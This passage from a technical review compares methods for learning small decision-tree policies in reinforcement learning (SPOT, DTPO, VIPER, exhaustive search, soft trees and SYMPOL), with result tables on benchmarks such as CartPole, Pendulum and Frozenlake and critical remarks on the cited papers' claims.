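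Finding an optimal tree in every round does not guarantee that SPOT's final tree is optimal. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimum if some tree of the permitted size represents an optimal policy. For problems like Frozenlake 12×12, where OMDT's best tree is still well short of 1, nobody has shown that this condition holds at depth 3. Without it, a new tree may improve the action in some states but worsen it in others that share a leaf with them, which makes the fixed values wrong. In theory, the weight Φ(s) is the number of visits to state s under the current policy, but Xiong and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in their experiments on return. A state that the tree never reaches then counts as much as one it passes through in every episode, so the waste that Vos and Verwer found in VIPER could recur.

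Xiong and colleagues tested SPOT on nine problems, four from the OMDT study and five protocol models from the benchmark collection of PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic systems. OMDT and SPOT each had 60 minutes. In a variant with a warm start, SPOT began from the tree that OMDT had found after five minutes. The normalised returns, rounded to two decimals, were:

| Problem | States | OMDT, depth 3 | SPOT, depth 3 | Warm start, depth 3 | OMDT, depth 4 | SPOT, depth 4 | Warm start, depth 4 |
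|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.02 | −1.01 | −1.00 | 0.39 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| CSMA 2-4 | 7,958 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
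| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| WLAN 0 | 2,954 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| WLAN 1 | 6,825 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At depth 3, SPOT and OMDT are close. Before rounding, SPOT is ahead on five problems and behind on four. The warm start falls below OMDT on three problems at this depth, although Xiong and colleagues write that it consistently beats both methods. On tiger and antelope it ends at 0.65, while SPOT reached 0.84 from a random start. The 506 per cent gain they report on CSMA 2-2 is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029. The gain on FireWire is large, from 0.05 to 0.64, but the table gives no spread for any figure.

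The evidence for SPOT is stronger at depth 4, where it beats OMDT on seven of the nine problems. OMDT's score on WLAN 1 falls from 0.99 to 0.38 as the depth rises, another sign that its solver did not finish.

Xiong and colleagues did not run VIPER, and their scores cannot be compared directly with those of Vos and Verwer. On tiger and antelope, OMDT scores 0.81 after one hour in Xiong and colleagues' runs but 0.52 after two hours in Vos and Verwer's. On tic-tac-toe, it scores −1.01 in one paper and 0.43 in the other. Either the normalisation or the set-up must differ, so we cannot tell from these figures whether SPOT would have found a better tic-tac-toe tree than the one VIPER produced in 21 seconds.

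## Trees learned from a simulator on classic control

OMDT and SPOT need a table of every state and every transition probability. In CartPole and similar control problems, positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can write down such a table, and the learner has only a simulator that returns the next state and the reward. VIPER works here because its teacher, a neural network, learns from the simulator. Methods that learn a tree directly need another way to improve it without a model. DTPO, by Vos and Verwer, uses the policy gradients of PPO. The search method in *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, runs candidate trees one by one and skips those that must behave like a tree it has already run.

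### One iteration of DTPO

DTPO starts training with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. Until training ends, the tree samples its actions from the probabilities in its leaves, so it keeps trying different actions. In each iteration, DTPO runs the tree for a batch of steps, estimates how good each action was, and refits the tree to better action probabilities. It uses the same batch to train the neural network that estimates state values.

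DTPO rates the action aₜ taken in state sₜ by its advantage Âₜ, which is how much better it turned out than the tree's usual behaviour in that state. The advantages come from the value network's prediction errors. The error of a single step with reward rₜ is

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is positive if the step went better than the network predicted. Since an action may pay off only later, the advantage also counts the errors of later steps, with shrinking weights:

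Âₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

Vos and Verwer set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, and rescale the estimates in each batch to mean 0 and variance 1.

The training objective is the batch average of

π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ.

It rises when actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The objective has no useful gradient with respect to the tree's thresholds, so DTPO differentiates it with respect to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities instead. For one recorded step, the derivative for action j is

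Âₜ · ([j = aₜ] − π_old(j | sₜ)),

where the square bracket is 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. DTPO adds this number to the logarithm of each probability and rescales the results so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The results are the targets for the next regression tree, which replaces the old one only if the objective improves.

In an invented CartPole example, the tree starts as a single leaf that gives both actions a probability of 0.5. Moving towards the side on which the pole leans has an advantage of +1, and moving away from it has an advantage of −1. For a recorded step in which the pole leaned left and the cart moved left, the derivative is +0.5 for "left" and −0.5 for "right", which raises the target for "left" to 0.73. A step in which the pole leaned left and the cart moved right gives the same target, because the negative advantage lowers the target for "right".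 All states in which the pole leans right get a target of 0.27 for "left". A test on the pole's angle separates the two groups of targets, so the regression tree splits on the angle and has two leaves. In the next iteration, the probability of "left" in the left-leaning leaf rises to about 0.85.

Real advantages are much noisier than these. A leaf predicts the average target of all the states that reach it, so it smooths out some of the noise.

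The procedure resembles gradient boosting, which improves a prediction by adding small trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining error. But DTPO replaces the old tree with the new one, so the policy never exceeds the size limit. A neural network keeps what it learned from earlier batches in its parameters, whereas DTPO fits each new tree from scratch and loses anything from the old tree that the current batch doesn't reflect. Vos and Verwer tried batches of 5,000 to 100,000 steps, found 10,000 enough for most problems, and suggest 50,000 for harder ones.

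Every tenth iteration, DTPO makes a deterministic copy of the tree by keeping only the most probable action in each leaf, then tests the copy on fresh episodes. After 1,500 iterations, it returns the best-performing copy.

On Frozenlake 12×12, VIPER used leaves on states that only a teacher would visit. DTPO should avoid this because all the data in a batch come from the tree's own episodes. But it still splits greedily and has to find the rewards by trial and error.

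### DTPO and VIPER with 16 leaves

Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 17 problems with at most 16 leaves per tree. Thirteen of the problems come from their OMDT study. The other four are CartPole, Acrobot, Pendulum and CartPole swing-up, a harder version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging below the cart. In their version of Pendulum, the agent can only apply full torque in one direction or the other, instead of any torque within a range. They also cut the robot's chance of destruction in each cell of 3D navigation to a fifth, because no reinforcement-learning algorithm had learned a good policy on the original problem.

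VIPER's teacher is a DQN trained for 10 million steps. A PPO network trained for the same number of steps is included only for comparison, because DTPO does not imitate a teacher. The table gives the mean undiscounted return and its standard error for eight of the problems, over three seeds with 1,000 test episodes.

| Problem | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 ± 121 | 494 ± 6 | 306 ± 112 | 493 ± 4 |
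| CartPole swing-up | 444 ± 18 | 414 ± 52 | 599 ± 104 | 517 ± 171 |
| Pendulum, two torques | −207 ± 56 | −628 ± 8 | −154 ± 4 | −149 ± 1 |
| Frozenlake 12×12 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 49.3 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 53.2 ± 0.5 |
| System administrator, tree layout | 4,843 ± 87 | 5,412 ± 112 | 4,840 ± 89 | 5,506 ± 14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
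| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

VIPER has the higher mean return on 10 of the 17 problems and DTPO on the other 7, but many of these leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. On CartPole, for example, DTPO is ahead by 127, but the standard error of VIPER's mean alone is 121. Only six leads are more than twice the combined standard error. DTPO has four of these (3D navigation, the tree-shaped computer network, tic-tac-toe, and tiger and antelope) and VIPER has two (Pendulum and Frozenlake 12×12). The 10-to-7 count is therefore weak evidence for VIPER, and even the stricter count is rough because there are only three seeds.

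Vos and Verwer point out that on 4 of the 17 problems, one of the trees has a higher mean return than both neural networks. The four are CartPole, Frozenlake 8×8, Xor and one of the system administrator problems. The margins are tiny (on CartPole, 493.75 against 492.62), so the trees matched the networks on these problems but did not clearly beat them. On swing-up and Pendulum, neither 16-leaf tree reaches the mean return of the better network.

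On the 13 problems shared with the OMDT study, DTPO beats VIPER on only 5, whereas OMDT beat VIPER on 8 and trailed on 2. The main difference is that DTPO has to discover where the rewards are. Frozenlake gives no reward until the player reaches the goal, which random play rarely does on a larger grid. On the 8×8 version, DTPO's return is 0.42 against VIPER's 0.85. OMDT had found a tree with half as many leaves that scored 0.95 of the optimum, so a good small tree exists, but DTPO usually fails to find it. PPO's return of 0.01 on the 12×12 grid suggests that policy gradients perform poorly there whatever form the policy takes.

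DTPO was much faster than VIPER in these runs. On CartPole it took a median of 0.6 hours on one processor core, while VIPER took 7.1 hours, nearly all of it spent training the DQN. Vos and Verwer expect that a better implementation would speed up this training considerably.

### How much the teacher explains

Vos and Verwer attribute the pattern of wins to the neural algorithms behind the two methods, with VIPER doing well where Q-learning finds a good policy and DTPO doing well where policy gradients work better. If so, VIPER should beat DTPO where DQN has a higher return than PPO, and lose where PPO's return is higher. This holds on 11 of the 17 problems, and on 4 of the 6 with a clear winner.

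VIPER's return tracks that of its own teacher, a DQN, much more closely. On 10 of the 17 problems, the mean return of VIPER's tree is within 4 per cent of the DQN's. The standard errors are also nearly equal, for example ±382 and ±384 in stock ordering, which suggests that the tree's return follows its teacher's from seed to seed. On these problems, 16 leaves are enough to preserve the teacher's return, so the tree's return depends on how good the teacher is.

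3D navigation is the clearest case of a tree failing because of its teacher. The DQN never learned to cross the grid, and the tree distilled from it earns nothing either. In the OMDT study, VIPER had an exact teacher on the harder original version of this problem and found an optimal tree with at most eight leaves, so neither the size limit nor imitation itself explains the 2024 failure.

Tiger and antelope also fits the explanation, since the DQN's return is 0.19 and VIPER's is 0.27, while PPO and DTPO both reach 1.00. But a better teacher might not have been enough on this problem. With an exact teacher and trees of depth 3, VIPER scored below random play, while OMDT found a much better tree of the same depth.

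The explanation fails on tic-tac-toe, where the DQN's return of 0.98 is practically the same as PPO's, yet the tree that imitates the DQN gets 0.67 and DTPO's tree gets 0.86. The state has 27 features and there are nine possible moves, so 16 leaves probably cannot encode the teacher's replies to all the positions that come up. A directly learned tree doesn't have to copy those replies and can use a few simple lines of play that beat a random opponent most of the time. Vos and Verwer do not examine the two trees, so this is a guess, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that imitation wastes leaves when the tree is too small for the teacher's policy.

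Pendulum contradicts the explanation in the other direction. Both networks do well there, with PPO slightly ahead, but DTPO's tree falls far behind VIPER's. Policy gradients work for a network on this task, but something goes wrong when they are used to optimise a tree. DTPO also succeeds on some problems where PPO does not, such as Xor, where DTPO gets the full 1,000 and PPO gets 488. PPO's return is therefore only a rough guide to DTPO's, and a much less reliable one than the DQN's return is to VIPER's.

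The comparison thus mixes the effect of imitation with the difference between Q-learning and policy gradients. VIPER can also imitate a PPO network, so giving it whichever teacher had done better would have helped separate the two, but Vos and Verwer did not try this.

A tree can also do better than its teacher. On CartPole, VIPER's tree averages a return of 367, compared with 306 for its DQN teacher. Selection may account for part of the gap, because VIPER fits up to 80 trees per run, tests each on 50 episodes and keeps the best, while Vos and Verwer mention no such selection for the DQN. On LunarLander, Ringer and Tokic's tree had a far higher return than its teacher. They suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Neither explanation has been tested experimentally.

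Even a perfect teacher does not guarantee a good tree. Cichocki (2025), in *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, used DAgger on Inverted Pendulum, a relative of CartPole in which the force on the cart can take any value between −3 and 3. The teacher, a network trained with the TD3 algorithm, kept the pole up for all 10,000 steps in each of 100 test episodes, and so did one of the distilled trees. A few rounds later, DAgger produced a tree that had almost the same structure but scored 597.

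Cichocki's explanation is that a good tree keeps the pole close to upright, so its episodes add no records of a pole that is about to fall. The next tree has few examples of the states in which a mistake ends the episode, and the fitting criterion, mean squared error, gives them no extra weight. Once a bad tree has let the pole fall many times, its episodes supply the missing records and the score recovers. DAgger returns the best tree from all rounds, so the temporary drop doesn't affect the final result. However, a run that stops after a fixed small number of rounds may miss the good trees, and a reader could easily mistake the bad tree for the good one.

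### Returns at different tree sizes

Vos and Verwer also varied the size limit from 2 to 128 leaves on four problems. They ran six seeds at each size and highlight the best, trained a new DQN for each of VIPER's seeds, and gave DTPO batches of 50,000 steps for 500 iterations. The smallest sizes at which they report near-optimal returns are:

| Problem | Leaves |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 |
| Frozenlake 4×4 | 8 |
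| Pendulum, two torques | 16 |
| CartPole swing-up | 64 or 128 |

The entry for swing-up is uncertain because the paper gives the size as 64 leaves in the text but as 128 or more in the figure caption. A short version of the paper by Vos and Verwer also mentions 128 leaves, for a tree found by DTPO. These sizes are from the best of six runs, so a typical run may need more leaves.

Even the larger tree is small next to a neural network. The PPO policy in the main comparison has two hidden layers of 64 units and 4,610 parameters on CartPole, while a tree with four leaves has three tests. But the tree size needed for a matching return depends heavily on the task, rising from 4 leaves for balancing to 64 or more for swing-up with the same cart and pole. To balance the pole, the policy only has to react to small deviations. For swing-up, it also has to build up momentum, catch the pole at the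 top and keep the cart near the centre, because the reward also depends on the cart's position.

Vos and Verwer find that VIPER and DTPO are roughly equal at 128 leaves when averaged over the problems. Differences appear in smaller trees, where the better method depends on the task. VIPER is better on Pendulum at 8 and 16 leaves, while DTPO is better on swing-up from 16 leaves upwards and remains better there at 128.

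The swing-up result seems to conflict with the main comparison, where VIPER's 16-leaf trees averaged 444 and DTPO's averaged 414. But the main comparison reports means over three seeds, while the size experiment shows the best of six runs, which favours DTPO because its returns varied more. DTPO's larger batches in the size experiment may also have helped. The experiment supports the claim that DTPO can find better small trees for swing-up, but not that it usually does.

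Vos and Verwer print one of the swing-up trees, which had a limit of 32 leaves. After merging, they count 29 "nodes", by which they apparently mean leaves. Its top tests divide the track into three zones:

- If the cart is far to the left, it moves right, unless the cart is moving left and the pole leans far left and is turning further left. In that case it moves left to stop the pole from falling.
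- If the cart is far to the right, the tree does the mirror image of this.
- In the middle, a larger subtree controls the pole according to its angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity.

Training does not force the two outer zones to be symmetrical, so their symmetry suggests that the tree reflects real structure in the task. Vos and Verwer concede that the whole tree may be too large to interpret exactly, and they leave the middle subtree, which does the actual balancing, unexplained. So a tree of about 30 leaves already loses some of the readability that justified using a tree, even though it is smaller than the size they call near-optimal.

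The tree size needed to match a given return also depends on what a test may contain. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) presents a method for training trees directly for return, with tests that combine several features. In its comparison with other methods, performance is almost the same on CartPole and differs by several per cent on Acrobot. On LunarLander, VIPER performs about as well as the new method but needs more than 1,300 leaves against 32. LunarLander has eight features, so 31 tests that each combine all of them with a threshold contain 279 numbers. VIPER's tree has at least 1,300 tests, each with one feature and one threshold. The oblique tree is still several times smaller by that measure, but the ratio is far below the 40 to 1 ratio of leaf counts, and a weighted sum of eight features is harder to read than a single threshold.

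### DTPO on Pendulum with more torques

A later bachelor's thesis, Kaptein's *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Action Environments* (2025), supports the finding that DTPO does badly on Pendulum. Kaptein reran DTPO with 16 leaves and the original settings over six seeds. With two torques, the mean return was −684 ± 39, close to the original −628. The thesis is not fully independent, because it was written at the same university and Vos was one of the supervisors.

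Kaptein then increased the number of torques available to the tree, spacing them evenly between full torque left and full torque right. The mean return rose to −500 ± 95 with three torques, but fell to −775 with four, −939 with eight and −1,052 with sixteen. With 64 torques it was −1,029. Odd numbers of torques often gave better returns than the even numbers next to them, perhaps because only the odd sets include a torque of zero. Kaptein tested this by adding zero to the even sets, but returns did not improve consistently.

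Adding torques cannot lower the best return possible with 16 leaves, because every set includes the two full torques, so any tree that works with two actions remains available with 64. VIPER had already found 16-leaf trees with two torques that average −207. This rules out, as stated, one of Kaptein's explanations for the decline, that 16 leaves cannot express a good policy over so many actions. Kaptein also suggests that neighbouring torques have nearly the same effect, which makes their advantages hard to tell apart, and that more actions need more data. These explanations fit better, so DTPO's trouble on Pendulum seems to come from its search for a tree. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that DTPO can get stuck in local optima, where every small change makes the policy worse although a much better policy exists.

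Kaptein's own extension, DTPO-c, lets each leaf output an exact torque. During training, the agent draws its torque from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are stored in the leaf. The finished tree uses only the mean. With 32 leaves, DTPO-c reached a return of about −200, matching a neural baseline called robust policy optimisation (RPO), a variant of PPO that adds noise to its actions during training. DTPO-c needed about 12.5 million simulated steps, compared with about 350,000 for RPO. The gap in computing time was much smaller, and DTPO-c had the higher return for roughly the first 400 seconds before RPO overtook it.

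The improvement from −684 to −200 shows that policy gradients can produce a good Pendulum tree. It does not show which change was responsible, because DTPO-c had exact torques, twice as many leaves and a third more training steps. The results also come from only three seeds and one task.

Cichocki reports comparable tree sizes for distillation with continuous actions. On Inverted Pendulum and on Swimmer, a simulated worm-like robot, trees with 12 leaves matched the teacher, while trees with fewer than 10 did badly. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, a tree with 1,000 leaves scored about 3,000 against the teacher's 3,766.

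### Searching through all small trees

A gradient method can miss a good tree within its size limit, as DTPO did on Pendulum and Frozenlake. An exhaustive search will find such a tree if it has time to finish. *In Search of Trees* makes this search practical for very small trees by using a simple property of thresholds.

Suppose the search is trying the thresholds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a test of the form "feature ≥ threshold". It runs the tree with threshold 1 and records the smallest value of the feature that passed the test, say 3.4. The same states would pass with threshold 2 or 3, so the tree would make the same decisions and, in a deterministic simulator, produce the same run. The search therefore skips to threshold 4. If no state passed the test, it skips all the remaining thresholds for that feature.

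In a larger tree, a single skip removes many candidates. With 40 possible tests, two actions and a full tree of depth 2, there are 40² × 2⁴ = 25,600 ways to fill in the rest of the tree for each root test. The search can skip a threshold at the root only after it has covered all the combinations below the current root test, and it uses the smallest passing value from all of their runs.

Three further rules save time:

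- The search tries smaller trees before larger ones, so among equally good trees it finds the smallest.
- It stops a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one so far. In a race to a goal that the best tree reaches in 50 steps, a rival that has not arrived after 49 is out.
- It skips trees whose left and right subtrees are identical, because the test above them has no effect.

To find one tree for many starting states, the search optimises the worst case. It runs each candidate tree from one start after another and rejects the tree at the first run that is no better than the worst run of the best tree so far. Most bad trees fail early, so additional starts add relatively little computation.

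The result is either the best tree within the size limit, judged by the number of steps rather than the usual reward, or a proof that no tree within the limit meets the goal. This guarantee covers only a fixed list of starting states and a fixed grid of thresholds. It also requires a deterministic simulator, a small set of actions and a limit on the number of steps. The method cannot yet handle problems where moves have random outcomes, such as Frozenlake.

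Demirović and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum, with two actions in each. A CartPole tree had to balance the pole for as long as possible, up to 10,000 steps, which is 20 times the usual 500. For trees of depth 2, the average run times were:

| Problem | Starts | Without skipping | With skipping | Trees run, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 3.1 s | 0.2 s | 2.2 million, 49,000 |
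| MountainCar | 1 | 4.7 s | 0.2 s | 518,000, 20,000 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 13.8 s | 3.2 s | 845,000, 126,000 |
| CartPole | 100 | 7.5 s | 1.3 s | 2.2 million, 88,000 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 6.6 s | 0.4 s | 518,000, 24,000 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 131.4 s | 23.9 s | 845,000, 205,000 |

With skipping, going from one start to a hundred multiplies the time by roughly 2 on MountainCar, 6 on CartPole and 8 on Pendulum. All runs used an ordinary workstation processor.

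The paper gives no table of returns, so its trees are hard to compare with those of DTPO and VIPER. It reports that the search found depth-3 CartPole trees that balance the pole for the full 10,000 steps. A depth-3 tree has at most eight leaves, so this is consistent with Vos and Verwer's finding that four leaves are enough for 500 steps. Demirović and colleagues decline to compare their method with others because, they say, no other method offers the same guarantee in the same setting. Comparing returns at equal size would still have been useful, because an exhaustive search could have shown how far DTPO and VIPER fall short of the best tree on a given threshold grid.

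The depth-2 trees for Pendulum don't show that fewer than 16 leaves suffice for the standard task, because the experiment changed the task. In the standard version, the agent loses reward for every step the pendulum spends away from the upright position, so it has to swing the pendulum up and keep it there. In this experiment, the run ends once the angle and the angular velocity are both within 0.1 of zero, so a tree has to bring the pendulum upright at low speed but doesn't have to balance it. Demirović and colleagues also narrowed the range of starting positions, because from some of the original ones no tree within the limits reached the goal in 10,000 steps.

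Searching a finer threshold grid usually takes longer. At depth 3, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per feature raised the time on MountainCar from 6 to 446 seconds and on Pendulum from 7 to 366. On CartPole the average time was erratic, at 102, 1,420, 10 and 287 seconds for 5, 10, 15 and 20 thresholds, and the spread between runs was larger than the average in all four cases. The search can stop as soon as it finds a tree that lasts 10,000 steps, so the time depends on how early it finds one, which probably depends on whether the grid contains a useful threshold.

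The number of tests is the tighter constraint. With the depth still limited to 3, the average times in seconds were:

| Most tests | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 39.9 | 14.1 | 5.4 |

On CartPole, adding a fourth or fifth test to the tree multiplies the search time by about 10, and adding a sixth multiplies it by a little over 3. A tree with 16 leaves, the limit in Vos and Verwer's comparison, has 15 tests. If each further test only tripled the time, a search up to that size would take about nine days on CartPole. If each multiplied it by 10, the search would take more than a thousand years. A search up to the 63 tests of a 64-leaf swing-up tree would take far longer at either rate.

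## Soft trees and the return lost when they are hardened

Exhaustive search becomes too slow for trees with more than a handful of tests. DTPO refits the tree in every iteration because an ordinary decision tree has no gradient. Soft trees have a gradient, but a person can read them only after they are hardened, which may reduce the return.

### The sigmoid test and the mixture of leaves

The two branch weights of a soft test add up to 1. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, compute the weight of the "true" branch as

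μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ))).

Here β holds one weight for each feature of the state x, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. If β·x exceeds φ by 0.1, the true branch gets a weight of 0.52 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 50.

The weight of a leaf is the product of the branch weights on the path to it. If the root sends 0.7 of a state down one branch and the next test sends 0.6 of that to a leaf, the leaf has a weight of 0.42. Each leaf ℓ holds a probability y(a) for every action a, and the policy mixes all the leaves, as Hellouin de Menibus (2025), in *SPLIT-PO*, writes out:

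π(a | x) = Σ over leaves ℓ of P_ℓ(x) · y_ℓ(a).

Moving a threshold now changes the policy smoothly. For a tree with one test, the derivative of π(a | x) with respect to φ is

−α · μ(1 − μ) · (y_true(a) − y_false(a)).

The factor μ(1 − μ) is 0.25 for a state on the boundary and about 0.01 for a state with a branch weight of 0.99. States near the boundary therefore account for most of its movement during training, and when the test is very steep, few states are close enough to contribute much.

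Silva and colleagues also asked whether Q-learning or policy gradients suit such a tree better. They used a chain of four states in which the correct threshold is 2.5, set the leaves to sensible values, and looked for thresholds at which the updates cancel out and learning stops. Q-learning had five such thresholds, one of them at 2.5, while policy gradients had only one, at about 2.465. They recommend policy gradients on this basis, though the evidence is a single toy problem with one feature.

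### How hardening changes the chosen action

Hardening turns the trained soft tree into an ordinary one in three steps:

1. In each test, keep only the feature with the largest weight and divide φ by that weight to get a threshold for the raw feature.
2. Replace the sigmoid with a sharp comparison.
3. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

As written in Silva and colleagues' paper, the first step compares signed weights, so it chooses a small positive weight over a strongly negative one. Some later methods compare absolute values.

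A hypothetical CartPole tree has one test, with weights of 0.6 for the pole's lean and 0.5 for its angular velocity, φ = 0.03 and α = 10. The true leaf moves right with probability 0.9, and the false leaf does so with probability 0.1. In one state, the pole leans right (0.2) but is swinging quickly back to the left (−0.5). Then β·x = 0.12 − 0.25 = −0.13, and μ = 0.17. The soft tree moves right with probability 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.1 = 0.23, so it usually moves left. Hardening keeps only the lean and sets the threshold to 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, so the tree no longer takes into account that the pole is swinging back. Since the lean of 0.2 is above 0.05, the hardened tree always moves right in this state.

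Hardening can change the action even if every test already uses a single feature. Suppose a state goes to the true leaf with weight 0.6, where "right" has probability 0.55, and to the false leaf with weight 0.4, where "right" has probability 0.05. The mixture gives "right" a probability of 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.35, so "left" is more likely. The hardened tree follows only the heavier branch and chooses "right".

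The mixture matters even more when actions are continuous. A soft Pendulum tree with torques of −2 and 2 in its leaves can blend them to produce any torque in between, but after hardening it can output only −2 or 2.

### Silva and colleagues' experiments

Silva and colleagues' 2019 work on soft trees appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2020. Soft trees go back at least to 1999, but earlier work had used them for supervised learning. Silva and colleagues trained them with PPO on four tasks: CartPole, LunarLander, a simulation in which two drones follow two spreading wildfires, and a StarCraft II mini-game in which three units hunt enemies called zerglings. The StarCraft II task has 37 features and ten actions.

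They tried soft trees with 2 to 32 leaves and reported the size with the highest return. They also trained soft rule lists, which are trees whose true branch always ends in a leaf. For comparison, they trained neural networks, and fitted ordinary trees to the recorded states and actions of the best model on each task. The mean returns were:

| Policy | CartPole | LunarLander | Wildfire | Zerglings |
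|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 ± 0 | 97.9 ± 10.5 | −32.0 ± 3.8 | 6.6 ± 1.1 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 ± 0.8 | −88 ± 20.4 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | 4.2 ± 1.6 |
| Soft rule list | 500 ± 0 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | 11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Hardened rule list | 414.4 ± 63.9 | −78.4 ± 32.2 | −39.8 ± 1.8 | 0.7 ± 1.3 |
| Neural network | 500 ± 0 | 87.7 ± 21.3 | −86.7 ± 9.0 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |
| Tree fitted to recorded actions | 66.3 ± 18.5 | −280.9 ± 60.6 | −67.9 ± 7.9 | −3.0 ± 0.0 |

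Hardening the tree barely lowers its return on CartPole and lowers it only a little on the wildfire task. On LunarLander the return falls from 98 to −88, and the best policy for the zerglings loses nearly all of its return. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) cites this work as showing that hardening is possible without sacrificing performance, which is true of the CartPole tree but not the LunarLander one.

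The best soft trees had 2 leaves on CartPole, 8 on the zerglings and 32 on the other two tasks. Two leaves are enough for a soft CartPole tree because its single test can weigh all four features at once. The size of the hardened tree that scored 499.5 is less certain, because Silva and colleagues print a hardened CartPole tree with two redundant decision nodes, and a two-leaf tree has only one decision node.

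The neural-network and fitted-tree baselines were both weak. The networks' hidden layers were no wider than the input, and the best network on LunarLander had no hidden layer. Its return of 88 is far below the 241 that a tuned network reached in a later study. The fitted tree's return of 66 on CartPole is unusually low, since VIPER averaged 367 in Vos and Verwer's experiments. The advertised sevenfold improvement over "batch-trained" trees depends on this low figure. The threefold improvement claimed for LunarLander is a ratio of two negative returns and has no clear meaning. The main text doesn't give the size of the fitted trees or the number of recorded states.

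Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to work out by hand what a policy would do in five states. Participants were faster with a hardened tree or rule list than with a simplified network, and rated both as easier to use. The researchers did not vary tree size, so we cannot infer from their results how large a tree can be and still be readable.

CartPole is a poor test of how much return is lost by hardening. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), soft and ordinary trees of depths 2 to 9, all distilled from a DQN, matched its return on an easier, 200-step version of the task. Hardening after training is still used, for instance in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025).

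### Keeping the tests sharp during training

One way to avoid the loss is to harden the tree before it acts at every training step, so that the agent collects experience with the same tree that people will read. ICCT, a 2022 method with a linear formula in each leaf, does this for continuous actions. Hellouin de Menibus added a switch to each test in ICCT's trees so that training can turn off the tests that don't help. On LunarLander with continuous actions, the resulting trees, some with one to three leaves, had returns between 130 and 285, compared with 287 for a neural network. Their sizes are not comparable with those of trees with plain leaves, because each leaf contains a formula.

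SYMPOL, described in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025), applies the idea to trees with plain leaves. It starts from a full tree of depth 7. Each of the tree's 127 tests stores a selection weight and a threshold for every feature, but uses only the feature with the largest weight. Because each feature has its own threshold, a test that switches from an angle to a speed, for example, doesn't have to reuse the angle's threshold.

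SYMPOL computes the sigmoid of the feature value minus the threshold and rounds it to 0 or 1. If the value is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the sigmoid of −0.2 is 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the state fails the test. The rounded result has a derivative of zero, so ordinary gradient descent would never move the threshold. SYMPOL therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which leaves out the rounding when computing the gradient. The derivative with respect to the threshold becomes −0.45 × 0.55, or about −0.25. If passing the test would have led to a better action, training lowers the threshold, and the state passes once the threshold falls below 0.3. The same estimator is used to train the selection weights, although only the largest one counts.

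A small change to a test near the root can redirect many states at once, so training such a tree is unstable. Marton and colleagues made four changes to deal with this:

- A neural network, not a tree, estimates the state values.
- The number of simulated steps between updates grows in stages to 128 times its initial value. Early updates are quick and later ones rest on more experience.
- The batch size grows at the same rate, which makes the gradients less noisy.
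- Weight decay keeps the selection weights and the leaf values small, so that a test can still change its feature and a leaf its action. It doesn't apply to the thresholds.

The neural value estimate affects the return most. When Marton and colleagues gave the value function the same tree structure as the policy, the return fell from 500 to 136 on CartPole and from −323 to −1,219 on Pendulum. Fixing the batch size lowered the return on LunarLander from −57 to −321. Removing weight decay did less harm overall, but still lowered the return on CartPole to 416. Training depends heavily on a neural network, as it does in Vos and Verwer's DTPO, although the finished policy contains none.

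### Which distillation method SYMPOL was compared with

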